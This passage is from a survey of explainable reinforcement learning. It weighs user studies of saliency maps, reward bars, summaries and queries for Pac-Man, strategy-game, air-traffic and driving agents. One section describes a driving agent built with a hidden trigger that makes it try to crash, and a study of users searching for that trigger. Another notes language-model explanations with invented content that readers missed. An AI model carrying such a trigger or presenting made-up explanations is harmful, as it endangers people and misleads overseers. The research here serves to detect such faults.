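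Hiding an input is also an imperfect test. Hiding several inputs together often ruined performance even when hiding each one alone did little harm. The result also applies only to the agent tested, because a new agent can learn the task without an input that the original agent needed. When the researchers trained new Hopper agents without one such input, most reached a return of about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original agent.

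Engelhardt and colleagues also warn that a sudden change in a plot of SHAP values over time may only reflect a change in the action, so it does not show that the input became more or less important. The same warning applies to the plots over time in the compressed-air study.

### A comparison with random scores

Researchers sometimes use a much easier test before reporting that an explanation matches domain knowledge. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the next state in two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They scored each input by how strongly the predicted state depended on it. The pole's angle ranked highest in the first task and the spacecraft's horizontal position in the second, and they report that these rankings "match domain knowledge".

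The only baseline was random attribution. The model's explanations varied 82% less between similar states than random scores did, but a fixed ranking taken from a physics textbook would not vary at all. A high score for horizontal position is also trivial to explain, because a spacecraft's next position is its current position plus a small movement. The bigger problem is that the scores come from a model of the environment, not from the policy. With the same model, an excellent policy and a terrible one would get the same explanation, so the method can't reveal errors in the policy.

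Another experiment in this survey came closer to a useful test. da Costa Cunha and colleagues added eight false cues to the pole task. The cues pointed to the right action during training and became noise afterwards. An ordinary agent's average return then fell from 416 to 15, and an analysis of its inputs showed that it had relied on the cues. However, unlike the control agents of Greydanus and colleagues, the comparison agent had no cues to ignore, so its clean result was guaranteed.

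### Explanations for air traffic controllers

Air traffic control has physical limits, such as how fast an aircraft can climb, but much of a controller's knowledge concerns safe procedure. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a deep Q-network to guide one aircraft across a 40-by-40-nautical-mile square of airspace with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the agent could turn the aircraft five degrees left or right, or keep it flying straight. Its six inputs were the aircraft's two coordinates, heading and distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

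Mehmeti and colleagues made saliency maps from the gradient of the highest Q-value and followed them through a sample flight. The zone's coordinates were most salient when the aircraft passed close to the zone, and the distance to the target was most salient on the final approach. They interpret this as a shift from safety to reaching the goal. A controller would probably find that sensible, but no controllers took part in the study.

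The zone was always in the same place, which seriously weakens this interpretation. The agent could learn to avoid it from the aircraft's position alone, and nothing in training could teach it what to do if the zone's coordinates changed. The gradient for an input can be large even if that input never varies. SHAP, however, would give both coordinates a score of exactly zero if its background states came from the same task, because the substitute for a missing coordinate would always equal the real one. Moving the zone would test the interpretation, as moving the coin does in CoinRun. Mehmeti and colleagues report no such test, so their maps can't show whether the agent would avoid a no-fly zone anywhere else.

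### Instructors who grade behaviour

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), experts judged the agents' actions, without attributions. The researchers adapted the basic course that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, gives its trainees under rules set by the regulator. Each agent controlled three simulated half-hour exercises that its developers had not been able to practise on. An instructor watched and graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then used the written reports to decide whether each skill was satisfactory.

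Hawk follows rules drawn partly from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes with an optimisation algorithm, so neither agent was a reinforcement learning policy. But the assessment works with any agent that can send commands to the simulator, and researchers are developing learned agents for this work, as in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026).

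In January 2025, Hawk was graded unsatisfactory in all four skills and Falcon in all but coordination. Both were unsatisfactory in safety, even though the assessors' comments confirm that they kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as the exercises require. Trainees learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions followed, and the agents often failed to do this. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. A reward that only penalised aircraft for getting too close would have missed this flaw, and the instructors found it without seeing why either agent acted as it did.

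The written comments also helped the developers, who changed Hawk after the first assessment to identify conflicts earlier and make sure aircraft left the sector at the agreed heights. In August 2025, it was satisfactory in everything except safety.

Carvell and colleagues also measured how much the experts agreed with each other, which few of the studies of explanations do. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, which is well above chance but low enough that two instructors could easily grade the same run differently. They agreed about as much on the agents' runs as on the trainees' runs.

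Grading behaviour can miss a learned policy's reliance on a shortcut. If the shortcut worked in all three exercises, the policy would pass, just as the Pong agents looked skilful until their opponent stood still. Instructors can recognise an unsafe habit from the policy's behaviour, but not which cue its neural network depends on.

Several of the same researchers have since studied controllers' reactions to explanations. In Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, controllers watched two types of agent with displays meant to make their decisions transparent. The controllers found the displays somewhat helpful, and seeing how an agent reached its decisions was essential to their trust. But their trust also depended on whether they could make sense of this information in live operation and whether the agent acted with professional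 competence. These findings are preliminary and concern trust, so they don't show whether controllers with the displays would catch more errors than controllers who only watched the traffic.

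## Strategy games and Pac-Man: do longer explanations help people?

People can come to trust an agent more without understanding it better, so several research groups have tested what people learn from explanations. They used games because an agent's next move in a game is easy to check. The first study explained single moves with saliency maps, and later studies added future rewards, stretches of play or the actions that a move makes possible.

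### Object maps of a Pac-Man agent

Iyer and colleagues, whose Q-difference formula was one of the methods in the chess comparison, gave 40 people two tasks. In the matching task, participants watched a five-second clip of a Pac-Man agent twice, then judged whether three saliency maps came from that clip. The wrong maps came from clips in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not rule them out by his position alone. Participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

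In the prediction task, each clip stopped just before an important move. Half the participants then saw screenshots of the last moments, and the other half saw saliency maps of the same frames. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, not a significant difference. However, the maps replaced the screenshots, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of adding maps to screenshots. The maps showed how much each object affected the agent, but not the walls or what the objects were.

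The averages also hide differences between clips. In one clip, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards ordinary pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted left, and almost all their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60% predicted down, which is where the agent went. Knowing the game misled people here, and the map helped. In another clip, the screenshot group did better.

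### Splitting an action's value by kind of reward

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested an explanation that extends further into the future. They built a small strategy game in which the agent's tank must attack one of the objects around it at each step. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends suffer damage. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

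Their method, reward decomposition, divides a Q-value by kind of future reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The sum runs over the kinds of reward c, of which this game has six, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts. Each Q_c is the discounted return that the agent expects from that kind alone. A separate neural network learns each part, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. A chart of the parts for each action gives the reward bars. (Towers and colleagues divided the return by when each reward arrives. This method divides it by what the reward is for.)

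In a hypothetical example, attacking a large fort has a bar of +90 for harm to enemies and one of −50 for harm to friends, for a total of 40. Attacking a small fort has bars of +60 and −15, for a total of 45. The agent attacks the small fort, and the bars show that it does so to protect its friends, even though it would earn more points for harming enemies at the large fort.

The bars explain a single choice but cover its consequences over many steps. The agent adds up these numbers when it chooses, so the bars are faithful to the choice in a way that a saliency map may not be. They can still be poor forecasts, and they don't show which inputs produced them. To show the effect of the inputs, Anderson and colleagues made saliency maps for each bar by changing one property of an object at a time, such as its size or whether it was a friend, and measuring how much the bar changed.

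### Describing the agent and predicting it

The participants were 124 students who had never taken a course in artificial intelligence. They were split into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and their group's explanation, if any. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

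The researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model, or understanding of the agent. The longer version of the study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), lists four ideas worth 25% each: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Participants also earned a small bonus for finer points and lost a little for mistakes.

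Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The 2019 paper doesn't report effect sizes, but they can be calculated from its test statistics. Among participants in those two groups, having both explanations accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores, which corresponds to a difference of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. Among all participants, seeing the bars, with or without maps, accounted for 5% of the variation (p = 0.012), and seeing the maps accounted for 2% (p = 0.086).

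Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both kinds of explanation to improve significantly. This doesn't mean that the two together worked better than the bars alone, and the 2019 paper doesn't report testing that.

Of the 46 people whose descriptions mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent had a flaw. It expected heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. The flaw came from its training algorithm, SARSA, which accounts for the random moves that an agent makes while exploring. Some of those moves hit friends, and the agent still expected the penalties after training, when the random moves had stopped.

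This is the closest the study comes to an expert check. If the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight people who mentioned the flaw would have seen them is about 0.3%, although the researchers highlighted this result after reading the answers. Only about one in eight of those who saw the bars mentioned the flaw. It's also unclear how much harm the flaw did, since the trained agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other choice. One participant argued that the agent attacked the strongest forts so that it would die before it had only friends left to attack. That would be a policy error, but the paper doesn't report testing this explanation.

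The explanations that helped people most in describing the agent sometimes made them worse at predicting it. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both maps and bars predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. No group was consistently better, and nobody improved with practice. At every decision, having both explanations added more time than the sum of what maps and bars each added alone. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. On two decisions where the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than guessing.

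### Summaries of important moments

Someone checking an agent that has played for hours must also decide which moments to look at. HIGHLIGHTS, a method Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, chooses states where the agent estimates that a wrong action would greatly reduce its expected reward. It measures a state's importance by the gap between the best and worst action values. Clifford F and colleagues later used this measure to rank trajectories.

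Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, replaced the worst Q-value with the second-best. Pac-Man has nine joystick actions, some of which do the same thing, so an agent may rarely try some of them, and its Q-values for those may be meaningless.

Suppose the Q-values at a junction are 30 for left, 22 for up, 5 for right and −40 for a diagonal that the agent never uses. The original measure gives 30 − (−40) = 70, mostly because of the unused diagonal. The new measure gives 30 − 22 = 8. But if another diagonal does the same as "left" and has a value of 29, the new measure falls to 1, even though turning right would still be 25 worse than turning left.

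Huber and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of play for each of three agents. One learned from the normal score, one earned rewards only for power pills (which make the ghosts edible), and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Each summary of an agent's play consisted of five short clips, centred either on random states or on the most important states with near-duplicates left out. Half the summaries of each kind had saliency maps laid over the video.

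The study's 133 participants were recruited online and divided into four groups. They first chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy. Then they compared the agents in pairs and chose one from each pair to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they chose the higher scorer.

| Summary | Average score for picking objects | Correct choice of agent |
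|---|---|---|
| Random states | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random states with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of states made the bigger difference. For picking objects, the effect size (rank-biserial correlation) was 0.34 without maps and 0.58 with them. An effect of 0.34 means that, ignoring ties, a person who saw HIGHLIGHTS would outscore a person who saw random states about 67% of the time. For choosing an agent, the effect was 0.30 without maps and a statistically insignificant 0.13 with them.

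The maps brought no significant improvement. The most promising signs were the rise from 54% to 65% in the table (p = 0.062) and higher scores for written descriptions when maps accompanied HIGHLIGHTS (2.13 points against 1.50, p = 0.088). With random states, the maps may have made people worse at picking objects. The researchers tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. That result could be due to chance, given how many comparisons they made.

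The scoring may also have underrated the maps. Two of the researchers decided in advance which objects were correct, based largely on each agent's rewards. They acknowledge that an agent may not look at those objects the way a person would, so someone who read an accurate map correctly could have lost points.

People also misread the maps. In pilot studies, some thought an agent was good because its map highlighted many areas. They took this to mean that the agent considered more information, but it had not yet learned what was important. Even if the maps were accurate, they gave these people false reassurance.

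### Failures that a summary leaves out

HIGHLIGHTS ranks moments using the agent's own Q-values, so it can miss the agent's errors. If the warning lamp fails, the lamp-following cart treats a low battery as a full one, and the gap between its Q-values falls from 43.4 to 5.3. HIGHLIGHTS would rank this moment among the least important, even though the cart is about to strand itself.

A rare failure may also be missing from the recording. A dangerous situation that comes up once in 20,000 steps on average has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 steps. Huber and colleagues did not test for this, because their agents differed in what they were rewarded for, not in hidden flaws. Adding situations that an expert considers dangerous, whatever the agent's Q-values, would be a good use of domain knowledge.

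### Reward bars and summaries together

The closest study to a replication is a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022). It replaced the saliency maps with reward bars and tested 127 people on a motorway driving task and 159 on Pac-Man. Participants had to work out which of two rewards an agent valued more, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane.

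The bars helped in both tasks, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man. Using both was no better overall than using the bars alone, which doesn't support the idea that people generally need a combination. The combination may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with both explanations and 44% with bars and random states, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

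The bars had an advantage in this study because they show the expected amount of each reward, and the questions were about which reward the agent preferred. Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have been too well suited to the task. If the designers had left something out of the reward, such as the safety of people near the cart, there would be no bar for it, and an expert would have to notice that it was missing.

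Septon and colleagues also found that, in the driving task, the bars made people's answers more accurate but did not raise their satisfaction with the explanations. This is a reason for caution about studies that report ratings. In *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, participants gave causal explanations an average of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.00 for letting them anticipate the next moves. These ratings measure how well participants felt they understood the agents, and the participants may have been wrong.

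### Explaining an action by what it enables

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, began by studying how people explain what agents do. Thirty people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations. They mentioned actions and features of the game most often. References to time came next, usually to something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers.

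Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, barracks enable the player to train soldiers, who destroy the enemy. However, the participants had to predict the agent's next action on the same page, just before writing their explanation, which may have prompted them to write about the future.

The researchers then built explanations that name the later action, which they call the distal action. Their method has three parts:

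- A small decision tree imitates the policy and supplies the immediate reason for an action.
- A hand-drawn causal graph links actions to their effects and to the agent's goals.
- A neural network predicts which later action the current one will enable.

For example, the explanation for training soldiers instead of building barracks is that the army has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and training more will enable an attack that will destroy enemy units and buildings.

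The reason comes from the tree, so it is only as faithful as the tree's imitation of the agent. The tree predicted the agent's action 97% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 73% of the time in LunarLander and 68% for a walking robot. When the tree predicted wrongly, its reason would have been for an action the agent didn't take.

In the main experiment, 90 people each saw three scenarios, with a different type of explanation in each. The causal explanations came from the same researchers' earlier method and did not name a later action. The table shows the share of correct answers. (For causal explanations in the first scenario, the paper prints both 50% and 53%, and its test statistic fits 53%.)

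| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in every scenario, but they beat causal explanations significantly only in the third. Participants predicted the agent's next action in the first two scenarios, whereas in the third they said what they would do to help it. An explanation that names the action the agent is preparing for gives a useful hint about how to help, much as SARFA's maps did for solving chess puzzles. The gain of 31 percentage points is impressive for teamwork, but it is weaker evidence that people understood the policy better.

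### Predicting a move and finding an error

Few of the participants in these studies were experts. In Anderson and colleagues' study, 97 of the 124 students had played strategy games for at least ten hours, but the game was new to all of them. Most of Huber and colleagues' participants had last played Pac-Man more than five years earlier. The 90 people in the StarCraft II experiment rated their experience with the game at 1.47 out of 5 on average. Experts might get more from the same explanations because they know what a good policy would do. They might also expect the agent to share their priorities, like the people who were sure that Pac-Man would go for the cherry.

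People can also predict an agent's moves without being able to find its errors. In ordinary Pong, someone who wrongly believes that the agent follows the ball will predict its moves about as well as someone who knows that it follows the opponent's paddle, because their predictions differ only when the opponent stops moving. To test whether an explanation exposes errors, researchers would need to ask people for predictions in situations where a sound policy and a flawed one behave differently.

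Later studies have extended the prediction test to more complicated systems. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants predicted the tasks of a team of agents better when the explanation covered how the agents depended on each other than when it described each agent separately. Other researchers test whether people can identify the agent's goal rather than its next move, as in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). Knowing the goal is more useful than knowing the next move to someone deciding whether to approve a policy.

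## Asking people to identify an agent's goal or fault

Researchers can test whether an explanation reveals an agent's goal by training agents for different goals and checking whether people pick the right one. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call for more tests like this, in which the answer is known. They argue that ratings of confidence, satisfaction and understanding measure people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it works. Such ratings may also depend on who takes part and how the questions are worded. Gyevnar and Towers consider actionability, meaning whether an explanation changes what people do, more important.

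### Measures with a right answer

For debugging, which includes both approving an agent before release and investigating its failures afterwards, Gyevnar and Towers list five measures:

- Next action: people predict one or more of the agent's coming actions. This is easy to check, but people may guess well, and single actions reveal little about a long task.
- Goal: people pick the agent's overall goal from a list. Researchers need a separately trained agent for each goal.
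- Sub-goal: people say what the agent is trying to achieve over the next few actions. This suits long tasks, but there is no agreed way to determine the right answer.
- Counterfactual: people say what would have to change for the agent to act differently.
- Time taken: quick answers may mean that an explanation is easy to use, but the measure is noisy.

They suggest measuring how well people and agents work together by the team's score, how often its members get in each other's way, and the time taken. They class the chess-puzzle experiment with SARFA maps as this kind of evaluation, which fits the view that the experiment tested the maps as hints.

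They also recommend including a group that sees no explanation, because people may do better or worse than chance for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Ratings are still worth collecting because they show whether people know how well they are doing.

### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, from October 2025, uses the second of these measures. The researchers trained four DQN agents, each with its own reward:

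- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each.
- Survive: +0.5 for each step alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for each step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The last goal makes no sense to a human player. The researchers included it because someone debugging an agent needs to recognise irrational behaviour too.

The study compared four kinds of explanation. One was a video of what the agent did from a similar position during training. Another described and plotted the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two covered only the next action. A SARFA map showed which objects influenced it, and a sentence stated what it was. Each of the 100 participants, recruited online, answered four questions per method, for a total of 400 answers per method, and rated their confidence in each answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

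| Explanation | Correct overall | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident | Answers given confidently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 38% | 49% | 57% | 68% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 35% | 33% | 37% | 45% |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 33% | 29% | 28% | 55% |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 18% | 25% | 24% | 47% |

People did clearly better than guessing on every goal only when they watched the videos. The videos helped partly because they show the agent's behaviour, so a viewer can see whether Pac-Man runs at the ghosts. Even so, when the agent's goal was to eat dots, slightly more people chose pills and ghosts (46) than dots (41).

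The expected rewards helped mainly with one goal. In 50.5% of cases, people recognised the agent that was trained to lose a life, probably because it was the only one with negative expected rewards. For the other goals, accuracy averaged about 30%.

When people were told the agent's next action in words, they correctly identified the goal of the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers, so much of that success reflects a preference for that answer. A group without explanations would have been a useful comparison. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain statement of the next action can sometimes serve as the baseline, and compared with that baseline, the SARFA maps didn't help.

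### Why a map may not separate seeking from avoiding

With SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People most often mistook the dot-eater for the agent that ate pills and ghosts, and they most often mistook that agent and the survivor for each other. For the agent trained to lose a life, 37 people chose "eat dots", and no other answer got more than 25.

One likely reason is that SARFA measures how much an object affects the agent's choice of action, regardless of which action the agent chooses. In an invented example, a ghost is to Pac-Man's left, and Pac-Man can only move left or right. The table shows the action values for two agents with opposite goals, and what happens when an experimenter removes the ghost.

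| Agent's goal | Value of left | Value of right | Value of either move without the ghost | Move chosen | Ghost's SARFA score | Ghost's Q-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 1 | 3 | 4 | Right | 0.55 | −1 |
| Lose a life | −1 | −3 | −4 | Left | 0.55 | +3 |

One agent tries to escape the ghost and the other tries to get caught, but both depend on it equally, so their maps are identical. The signed Q-difference that Iyer and colleagues used would distinguish them, although it had other problems in chess. Showing the chosen move next to the map would also help.

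The researchers' broader explanation is that the features people consider important for a goal may differ from those the network uses. A viewer might expect the map for a dot-eating agent to highlight dots, but the agent also has to detect ghosts to keep eating. Someone who picks the goal that seems most related to the highlighted objects will then choose the wrong goal.

However, the maps may have been uninformative rather than misleading. If everyone had guessed at random, there would have been about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that the right answer was not the most common choice for any of the four goals. The overall accuracy of 22.5% is also too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show that the maps made people less accurate.

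### Confidence without accuracy

People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the videos. With SARFA maps, they gave nearly half their answers confidently, but those answers were right about as often as guesses. People's ratings of how well they understood each method were also a poor guide to accuracy. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding of the videos at 3.56 and of the next action in words at 3.50, although accuracy with the two methods differed by 24 percentage points. The expected rewards had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest rating for understanding, 3.01.

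*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports that its participants also did poorly while feeling confident. They saw game images altered so that a Pac-Man agent would choose another action, then tried to name the two rewards that mattered most to the agent.

Knowing Ms. Pac-Man doesn't seem to have made a large difference to participants' accuracy. Their experience with the game and with AI, together with their age, gender and education, accounted for 22% of the variation. But few of them were likely to be experts, and some said the instructions or explanations had confused them. The survey also had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions, and four questions per method were too few to judge any one person's ability.

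### Finding the cause of a known failure

People can choose an agent's goal from a list without finding a fault. Studies of faults can test whether people notice that something is wrong or, as two recent studies did, whether they can work out the cause once they know.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) explains an agent's behavior with pictures of what the agent expected to see. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second network to run this prediction backwards. Given an action the user would have preferred and the state it would have led to, the second network generates the earlier state in which the agent would have been expected to choose that action. For example, if a robot walks past a stove that someone has moved,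 the picture might show the stove in its old place.

The study's 70 participants watched a simulated robot try to make coffee from odd ingredients such as lava, so that common sense about kitchens would not help. The researchers had trained the agents in a fixed layout and then changed something in it. All participants knew that the robot had failed or worked inefficiently, and they saw a video and four snapshots. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a picture of the expected state beside each snapshot. To identify the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

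| Change to the layout | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is a large improvement, and the explanations didn't make people noticeably slower. But the task was easier than it would be in practice, because comparing the two pictures could reveal what had changed, and one of the four snapshots showed the moment when the agent first went wrong. Real users would have to find that moment themselves and know what the agent should have done.

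The last kind of change is the most relevant to expert checks. The missing object played no part in the recipe, but the agent still did worse without it, presumably because it had learned to use the object as a landmark. Only 10 of 37 people identified this shortcut even with the explanation, compared with 1 of 33 without it. Someone who reasons from what the task requires has little cause to suspect an object the recipe doesn't use.

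People who saw the explanations also reported more trust, although the robot had trouble in every scenario. Some of that trust may have been in the error reports, since at least one question was about "the tool". But if people trusted the robot more because they understood its failures, the explanations could make them too comfortable with a brittle policy.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024), in *ASQ-IT*, let people ask for the evidence they wanted. Their system searches a library of recorded driving for clips that match a query. Users choose conditions from menus, and the system turns them into a logical formula. For clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and stays behind one until it reaches lane 4, the formula is

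(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

Here ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame", and U means "until". In a preliminary study, people with no training in logic correctly matched queries to clips or descriptions about 90% of the time on four of six questions.

For the debugging study, Amitai and colleagues built an agent with a hidden trigger. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, when a second policy took over and tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for the trigger. Eight used queries, and five watched up to 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments when the agent's choice matters most.

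After practising on another faulty agent, the students learned what the fault was and watched two clips of it. They suggested possible triggers, used their assigned system to check them, and gave a final answer. An exact answer scored 3, an exact answer among several suggestions scored 2, and a partly correct answer scored 1.

| Group | Average score before checking | Average score after checking | Exact final answers |
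|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The query group improved, while the HIGHLIGHTS group got worse. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS students first suggested the exact trigger, but three of them later switched to an answer that was only partly correct. The HIGHLIGHTS group could not ask for clips that would have settled the question, such as one of the car driving above another car in a different lane. One student said that watching the same behaviour repeatedly wouldn't help, because the aim was to refute a hypothesis. Students using queries could look for a case that might refute theirs.

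The study had 13 participants, so it is better evidence of how they worked than of which system is more effective. If the systems were equally good, chance alone would give the query group at least this large a lead in exact final answers about 32% of the time. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that an experimenter sat with each student.

The menus also made the fault easier to find, because they included both parts of the trigger. An expert chooses the menu conditions in advance, and several students suspected conditions that weren't available, such as speed. A trigger based on speed would have been much harder to confirm. Queries also can't find situations that never occurred in the recordings.

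### Picking the flawed agent out of two

In other studies, participants choose which of two agents has the fault. The hint-pixel survey, for example, asked which of two Breakout agents was more robust. This is closer to noticing a fault, but the question already suggests that the agents differ. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people who were not machine learning experts had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The researchers had hidden the flawed agent's own ship from it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* that the share of participants who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% with the explanations.

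The explanations were altered images in which the agent would have chosen a different action. Examples in *GANterfactual-RL* show how they can reveal this fault. For the flawed agent, the ship stayed in the same place in the altered images even when the new action was the opposite of the original, whereas for a normal agent it sometimes moved. To interpret this difference, a viewer needs to know that the ship's position should affect its next move, as anyone who has played the game would.

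Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, asked a similar question about safety. Their agents had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forced some harmful actions on them. One agent in each pair had a safety mechanism, which was AdvExRL, RRL-MF or SQRL. The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: estimates of future reward and risk at particular moments, a graph summarising the policy, and xSRL, which combined the two. Thirty participants saw each combination of mechanism and explanation, for a total of 270. The table shows how many chose the safer agent.

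| Safety mechanism | Estimates only | Graph only | xSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 40% | 83% | 70% |
| RRL-MF | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| SQRL | 77% | 80% | 83% |

On average, people scored 84% with the graph alone and 81% with xSRL, while guessing would give 50%. Adding the risk estimates therefore brought no measurable benefit here, and with 30 people per group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

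The bigger problem is that participants had watched videos of an agent failing under attack and of a protected agent succeeding. Shefin and colleagues say that the graphs also let people see whether an agent reached its goal, and that this directly influenced their choice. Someone who has seen one agent crash and another arrive safely does not need to understand either policy to say which is safer. No group made this choice without an explanation, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the videos.

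Asking people to choose between two agents also doesn't separate false reassurance from false alarms, because a wrong choice both approves the flawed agent and rejects the sound one. Someone deciding whether to approve a single policy can make either mistake without the other.

### Spotting invented content in an explanation

An explanation written by a language model can be wrong, so people may also need to find faults in it. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to limit such errors by first training a decision tree to imitate the agent. For each action, they gave the language model the tree's path of yes-or-no tests and asked for an explanation in plain language.

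A simulated search-and-rescue task with two agents, an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats victims, showed the need for this. When an agent was exploring every room before rescuing anyone, some of its moves could also have been part of an immediate rescue. GPT-4 identified the exploring strategy in 18 of 20 such cases when it had the tree's path. With only examples of the agent's behaviour, it identified none, because it assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people. An expert who knows what rescuers normally do could make the same mistake.

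In the user study, 29 participants predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The explanations came from the tree-based method, a language model given only examples of behaviour, a template that put the tree's path into words, or a human domain expert. With the tree-based explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation and 14 times as high as with the example-based ones. These ratios suggest that the example-based explanations made predictions worse. The study found no significant difference between the tree-based explanations and the human expert's.

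People's preferences didn't match these results. They preferred the human expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, although they predicted about as well with either. They showed no significant preference between tree-based and example-based explanations, despite the large difference in usefulness. Some participants rated an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. In interviews, they said they knew that an example-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent.

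Participants also marked anything they thought was factually wrong or illogical. These marks were not significantly related to the content the language model had invented. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors. The result is consistent with that conclusion but too uncertain to establish it. The estimated odds of marking an explanation were 1.6 times as high when it contained invented content, but the reported error implies a 95% range from about 0.3 to 10. The participants were university students, so specialists might do better, but they were also told to look for errors, which ordinary users may not do.

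### Noticing a fault without being told

None of these studies measured how often people notice a fault in an agent they have no reason to suspect. In the coffee and driving studies, participants knew something had gone wrong and looked for its cause. In the two-agent studies, they knew they had to find a difference. The goal-identification study came closest in one respect, because an agent trained to lose a life would be a badly flawed Pac-Man player, but participants knew this was one of the four possible goals.

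The best evidence on whether people notice flaws unprompted is still indirect. It comes from the eight people who mentioned a flaw in Anderson and colleagues' strategy-game agent without being asked, and from the difference a warning made in Adebayo and colleagues' study of image classifiers. A direct test would show people sound and flawed agents one at a time and ask whether each was fit for use.

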